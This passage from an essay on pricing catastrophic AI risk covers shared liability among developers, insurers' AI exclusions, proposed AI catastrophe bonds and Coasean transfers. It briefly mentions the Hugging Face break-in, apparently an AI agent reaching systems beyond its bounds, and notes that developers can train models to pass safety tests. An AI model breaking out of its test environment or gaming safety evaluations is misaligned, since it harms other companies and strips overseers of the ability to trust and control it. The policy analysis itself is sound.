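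An obvious problem is moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when somebody else pays. Friedman's main safeguard is that nobody else would pay until the company at fault had spent everything it had. He recognizes that this could backfire, because the failed company might have been close to an important safety discovery, or a more reckless rival might buy its assets. A government could instead start the shared payments earlier and make the company repay them over time. Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears the damages that a bankrupt company can't pay. His scheme would pass those damages to rivals, who are in a better position to complain.

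The scheme has other drawbacks. A formula based on compute and revenue charges a company for being large, so a company would gain nothing from being more careful than another of the same size. A small company with a 2% share of the bill in the example would owe $18 billion for a disaster it had no part in. That could bankrupt it, which gives investors a reason not to fund newcomers. Companies would also have to let competitors examine their most valuable secrets, and those competitors couldn't make them change anything unless the law or a mutual gave them that power.

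Even together, companies could pay only a limited amount in damages. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Six companies worth $1 trillion each could pay at most $6 trillion, enough to cover 600,000 deaths at $10 million each. In practice they would have less, because a disaster caused by AI would probably reduce the value of all six at once.

### Why insurers are pulling back

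Insurers make money by estimating risks, and they often reduce them too. An insurer will inspect a factory's boiler before covering it, and charge more if it looks unsafe. But many insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, the law firm Vorys advised companies to check their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies for gaps in cover.

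AI risk is hard to insure partly because insurers lack past losses to price it from, and partly because the losses may all come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies against a $1 million loss that each has a 1% chance of suffering each year. If the losses are unrelated, about 100 companies claim each year, and the total is close to $100 million and almost never above $130 million. But if all 10,000 companies use the same AI model and one flaw would affect all of them, there are no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion of claims in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion on hand to cover the bad year.

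A law that required AI developers to buy insurance would run into the same difficulty. Insurers could refuse to sell it, and the requirement would then work as a ban. Or the law could cap liability, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear plants, which would make the risk insurable but leave the public to bear the largest losses. Weil opposes such a cap for AI because it would help compensate victims but do little to prevent catastrophes.

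### Bonds that lose money in a disaster

Investors can hold risks that insurers can't, and they already hold some hurricane and earthquake risk through catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. A developer sets up a separate legal entity that sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly sum, called a coupon. Investors get their money back when the bond ends unless a disaster that fits the bond's definition occurs, in which case some or all of the money goes towards paying for the damage.

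The proposal calculates the coupon from the share of the money that investors expect to lose in a year:

coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

The risk multiple compensates investors for taking a risk they understand poorly. It has usually been between 2 and 5 for existing catastrophe bonds, and the proposal assumes 4 to 6 for AI. With an expected loss of 2% a year, the coupon is 10% to 14%. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could provide between $350 million and $500 million of cover. At $10 million a life, $500 million would cover 50 deaths. According to the proposal, the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

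The bonds are also meant to make developers safer. An independent body would score each developer on a Catastrophic Risk Index, based on audits and on tests by organizations that already evaluate AI models, and developers with poor scores would pay higher coupons. If the worst developer paid 14% and the best paid 10%, the difference would be $4 million a year on a $100 million bond and $40 million a year on a $1 billion bond. Even the larger incentive is small compared with the cost of a $1 billion safeguard.

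The proposal compares the index to credit ratings, but these can be unreliable. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rated mortgage bonds took fees from the banks that sold them, and they gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed. An AI safety index would also depend on tests that developers can train their models to pass. Unlike a tax office, investors who could lose money would at least have a reason to question a high score.

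A bond also needs an exact definition of the disaster. It could pay out when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay out when the whole industry's losses pass a certain level, which avoids arguments about who was responsible but makes each developer's own safety matter less. Or it could pay out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. That is quick, but such a rule might have cost investors all their money over the Hugging Face break-in, where the damage seems to have been limited. The proposal suggests combining the first and third options, so that a measurable event would freeze the money and a court would later decide whether to release it.

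### What the price would reveal

If such bonds traded, their price would help officials estimate the risk. Suppose investors demanded a coupon of 14%. With a risk multiple of 6, they expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and with a multiple of 2, about 4.7%. An official could therefore estimate the expected loss from the coupon to within a factor of about 2.3, which is far better than the range of one in a million to one in 100 that makes a risk-based tax so hard to set. According to the proposal, a lack of buyers at a plausible price would also be evidence that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed.

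The price of a catastrophe bond would reflect only the disasters its terms cover, and only losses up to the amount investors had put in. If a bond pays out in full whenever damage exceeds $500 million, investors lose the same amount in a disaster that kills 50 people as in one that kills 50 million. The coupon therefore reflects how likely damage is to exceed $500 million, but not how far beyond that it might go.

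Investors could buy a second bond that pays out only above $5 billion, and the two prices together would show how quickly the probability falls as disasters grow. Suppose they imply a 2% chance of losses passing $500 million in a year and a 1% chance of losses passing $5 billion. If the chance kept halving with every tenfold increase in damage, the yearly chance of a $3.4 quadrillion loss would be about one in 5,700. If the second chance were instead 0.5%, and the chance kept falling to a quarter with every tenfold increase, the result would be about one in 650,000. The prices could distinguish between these two patterns up to $5 billion, but extending either one to $3.4 quadrillion means assuming that it holds for losses 680,000 times larger.

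The bond's price does not reflect the risk of extinction. An investor who thinks there is a 5% chance that everyone will be dead next year has no reason to ask for a higher coupon, because no other investment would pay him then either. Interest rates in general might reflect the risk. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if people expected extinction soon, they would save less, and interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to make them much richer, so an official couldn't tell from a high rate which outcome investors expected, or which AI model was creating the risk.

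### Paying by distance from the average

Andrei and Garlappi look for a rule that works even when regulators know very little and companies disagree. They call the payments in it Coasean transfers, because they copy the price that would emerge if people could trade the external cost in a market. The formula is short:

payment to a company = (its activity − average activity) × price

The price depends on an outcome that everybody can observe afterwards, such as the change in temperature or total emissions. If the activity is harmful, the price is negative, so a company that does more of it than average pays and a company that does less receives money. The payments add up to zero, so the government neither raises nor spends anything.

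One of their examples is an AI arms race, in which companies invest in data and AI to take customers from one another. Total profit stays the same however much they invest, so the investment is a waste for society, but each company still gains by investing. The table adds invented numbers to this example. Each unit of investment costs a company $1 million more than the one before, and the companies expect a price of −$4 million a unit.

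| Company | Value it expects from each unit | Units with no scheme | Units with the scheme | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 million | 12 | 8 | Pays $8 million |
| B | $10 million | 10 | 6 | None |
| C | $8 million | 8 | 4 | Receives $8 million |

Every company invests four units fewer, including B, which pays nothing. B holds back because any extra unit would move it above the average and cost it money. The regulator doesn't need to know what a unit is worth to A, B or C. If the race turns out to be more wasteful than expected, the price becomes more negative, whereas an ordinary tax would stay where the regulator set it. Andrei and Garlappi prove that, under their assumptions, no scheme can do better while the companies keep their information to themselves. They also find that every company would vote for the scheme before learning its private information. Afterwards, a company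 that expected to be above the average might well object, and the leading AI developers already know they are above it.

The proof assumes so many companies that none can affect the average, but when there are only three, each can. If B adds one unit, the average rises by a third of a unit, so B moves only two thirds of a unit above it and pays $2.67 million instead of $4 million. The regulator could fix this by comparing each company with the average of its rivals, and the payments would still add up to zero. But a large developer could also affect the outcome and therefore the price. Andrei and Garlappi say they take no position on cases with few participants, or on outcomes that a contract can't be based on.

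Paying companies to do less also attracts companies that do nothing. If a fourth company joined the scheme in the table and invested nothing, the average would fall to 4.5 units and the newcomer would collect $18 million, most of it from A. The regulator would have to decide who counts as a competitor, which is easy for power stations and harder for AI start-ups.

The formula was designed for an arms race that wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone, and it fits catastrophe badly. Nobody pays before a catastrophe, because there is no outcome to base a price on, and nobody would be left to pay or be paid after an extinction. After a large catastrophe that people survived, companies above the average would owe far more than they own, and most of the money would go to the companies below the average instead of the victims.

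Pricing the risk has a deeper problem, which would remain even if everyone survived the catastrophe. The right price is the social value of a change in the outcome multiplied by how much each unit of activity changes that outcome. Andrei and Garlappi assume that the regulator knows how much each unit changes it. Scientists have a fair estimate of this for carbon dioxide, where it is how much each tonne warms the planet. The equivalent for AI is how much one more unit of investment adds to the chance of catastrophe, which is what the tax official and Weil's jury were trying to find.

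A regulator could use a more common outcome, such as the number of times a year that AI agents break into other companies' systems. It would still have to guess how many break-ins correspond to one catastrophe. Companies below the average would earn more when the count rose, so they would want to report their rivals' incidents, while companies above it would try to hide their own.

Andrei and Garlappi's other example, cybersecurity, fits AI better. When one company protects its systems, attackers find it harder to use those systems to reach other companies, but the company isn't paid for this benefit and so spends too little. With a positive price, companies that spent more than the average on security would receive money from those that spent less. Break-ins happen often enough for a regulator to count them and adjust the price, and the scheme could cover spending on keeping AI agents inside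 their test environments. It would deal with accidents like the one at Hugging Face if companies couldn't pass off ordinary spending as security spending.
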